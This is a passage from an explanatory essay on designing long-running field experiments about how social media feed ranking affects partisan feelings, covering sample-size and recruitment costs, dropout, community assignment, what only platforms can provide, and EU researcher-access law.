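Researchers would also need to record the accounts people follow at the start, at withdrawal and at each survey. Gauthier and colleagues collected follow lists only after their final survey, so they could compare the groups but could not see when anyone had followed an account. The effects of likes and viewing time also carry over, because a platform's algorithm learns from them. After six months on a new feed, the restored one may therefore still differ from what the person would otherwise have seen. The researchers would have to save the restored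 feeds too, to separate lasting feelings from continuing exposure.

If ratings vary as much as they did on X, detecting a remaining effect of 0.5 degrees requires 9,800 final answers per group. With four groups and a 60 percent dropout rate, that means recruiting 98,000 people. Stray and colleagues screened over 250,000 people to recruit 9,386, spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and report that they practically saturated the American market research industry for a few weeks. At the same rates, recruiting 98,000 people would cost about $4 million and require screening more than 2.6 million.

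Keeping participants is the easiest way to save money. Stray and colleagues suspect that many people uninstalled the extension because they were confused about when they would be paid, and recommend clearer terms and monthly emails. If dropout fell to 30 percent, 56,000 recruits would be enough, and three closely spaced surveys at each date would reduce that to about 35,000. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows that combining at least two of four design practices, one of which is online surveys, can greatly reduce cost and bias.

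Assigning communities instead of individuals would roughly triple these numbers under the earlier assumptions. A sensible compromise would be to run two experiments. One would assign individuals to all the groups to measure persistence. The other would assign communities to groups A and D only, to measure part of what happens when people's friends change too.

### What only platforms can provide

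Independent researchers could build most of the individual version with a browser extension and enough money. They could not change feeds in phone apps, choose from every post available to a platform, or erase what its algorithm learned during the treatment. They would also struggle to find enough participants in each community. Because Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation, they had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used and accept a smaller sample.

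A platform could solve many of these problems cheaply. It could take a random group of users whom it had long kept on a chronological feed, survey them about the political parties, restore the usual ranking for a random half, and survey everyone again over the following year. This would be a long experiment covering every device people use. It would need stronger protections than Meta's 2020 project had, including a complete log of ranking changes and a say for outside researchers in which questions to study.

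Laws on researcher access mostly cover data rather than experiments. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers non-public data for studying systemic risks in the EU, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. The Act separately requires these platforms to share public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it. The United States had no comparable federal law at the start of 2026.

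Access to data could remove some of the limits. Researchers could check what people saw on their phones, when the ranking changed, and how creators responded. They could also request the results of a platform's own tests, but these would reveal little about partisan feelings unless the company had asked users about them. The European law does not entitle researchers to change anyone's feed, so they would still need a company's consent to assign whole communities to different rankings or to withdraw a ranking from phone apps at random times.
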